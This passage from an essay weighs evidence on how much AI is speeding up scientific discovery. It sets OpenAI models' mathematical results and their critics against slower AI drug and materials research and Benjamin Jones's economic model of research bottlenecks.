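The minimum in the third step was also a discovery. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed this while reading the paper. For general circuits, earlier minimums for problems like this had grown only in proportion to the length of the list. This one grows faster, a result researchers had sought since the early 1970s, and Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result. OpenAI had not announced it, and Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, according to Zamir, it isn't clear whether anyone on OpenAI's team had noticed.

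People can't use a discovery they don't know about. Many of the October papers are more than 100 pages long, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what is in them. The time people need to read may therefore already be limiting progress in mathematics, the field where AI faces the fewest obstacles.

### Whether AI only repeats known work

These results refute sceptics' long-standing claim that language models can only repeat what people already know. Many experts leaned towards a matrix exponent of 2, so the model can't have copied the right answer from them. In May, an OpenAI model had also contradicted expert opinion on a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, until its model found arrangements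 that do. Human researchers adapted the model's technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

A more modest claim survives, that AI mostly combines methods people already have. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that begins where one of his own papers stopped. He writes that it gets past the limits of his approach with techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other areas. He also found the model's published reasoning opaque, with a leap of intuition in the middle. But a great deal of good human research also carries a method from one field to another, and no person can read every field.

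Some mathematicians doubt that solved problems are the right thing to count. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry before these had produced new techniques and questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, calls the October release a disorganised mess and says that some of the proofs are wrong. Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with computer-checkable code, and thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts that lacked it. That is a small number of failures so far. The letter's warning is more serious for this reply, because a method of invention has to keep supplying ideas that lead to further ideas.

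### Cells, crystals and patients

Laboratory results are real but much less dramatic. In August 2025, researchers at MIT reported in *Cell* that they had used AI to design more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They made and tested 24. Seven killed bacteria, and two worked in infected mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA. The next month, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that it had used AI to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. It tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. In both cases AI produced designs that worked, but researchers still had to make and test candidates to find out which ones did.

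The most advanced case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually destroys the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients in June 2025. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 on a placebo. But only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico says finding the drug took about 18 months. Testing it in people had then taken about three years, with larger trials still to come.

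Other drugs have failed at this stage. Recursion, a company that uses machine learning to analyse images of cells, tested a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain on 62 patients. The early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today* found that 24 AI-discovered drugs had completed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, and that 21 of them had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that AI has become good at designing safe molecules, though it is not yet better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

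The best-known evidence from materials science has been discredited. The 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used an AI tool. This result would have supported the reply well, because it measured the output of a whole research organisation. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley claimed that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new. Even checking whether a material is new can take experts months.

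### What slow steps do to the total

A computer took 17 hours to formalise and check the Navier–Stokes proof, but a drug trial takes months or years however clever its designer is. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the weak-links model), works out how much such slow steps hold back a whole field. In his model, the effect of AI depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research.

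His main examples assume fairly strong bottlenecks, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, progress per dollar can then rise by this much:

*greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of research spending on all other tasks)²*

The share is squared because the laboratory gains twice. It gets unlimited amounts of the tasks AI does, and it can spend the money it saves on the rest. About two thirds of research spending goes on people and one third on equipment, materials and buildings, which gives these limits:

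| What becomes infinitely productive | Spending on all other tasks | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what equipment, materials and buildings contribute | 83% | 1.44 |
| All of what they contribute | 67% | 2.25 |
| All of that, plus 25% of people's tasks | 50% | 4 |
| All of that, plus 90% of people's tasks | 7% | 225 |
| 90% of people's tasks, but no equipment, materials or buildings | 40% | 6.25 |

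Jones's 225-fold figure assumes that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. The bottom row applies his formula to a more realistic laboratory, where AI does nearly all the thinking but the equipment stays the same. Progress there speeds up about sixfold, and the limit would be ninefold even if AI replaced every researcher.

This explains much of the difference between mathematics and medicine. A mathematician needs little equipment, so Jones expects that a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design. In drug development or particle physics, he expects that even superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly. For example, AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important task vastly faster but did little by itself to speed up drug development.

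The strength of the bottlenecks is uncertain. Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In every field, a team's weaker members held back its results more than its stronger members raised them, and the size of this effect in the typical field matched the value he uses in his examples. But the study looked at differences in a team's people, not its machines. Jones proposes experiments that would measure the same effect for AI.

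The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could pick better drug candidates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI could pick candidates that succeed twice as often, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. There is no sign of this yet in second-phase trials, where four of ten AI-derived drugs succeeded, but those drugs came from much older AI systems than today's.

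### From faster discovery to growth

Even if research speeds up, the economy still has to turn the results into growth. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow steps limit each field of research and slow fields then limit the economy. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that people will keep running into barriers when they try to use new ideas.

The mathematical results illustrate the gap. A proof that fluids can blow up in theory doesn't change how engineers design a wing. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that the matrix result won't make computers or chatbots faster any time soon. The October method with an exponent near 2.25 is a real algorithm, but nobody has found a case in which it beats existing software. Some of this work may become useful later, as number theory did in encryption, though that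 took centuries.

Jones calculates that to speed up progress in a field tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of people's research tasks, even if the AI and all the field's equipment were infinitely good. Speeding up growth in the whole economy that much would require something similar in most fields at once. He thinks a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible and would still matter enormously in the long run. If total factor productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years instead of about 15 times. That extra 0.8 percentage points a year would contradict the trend version of the "nothing ever happens" view, but the electricity version allows for about that much, at least for a decade or two.
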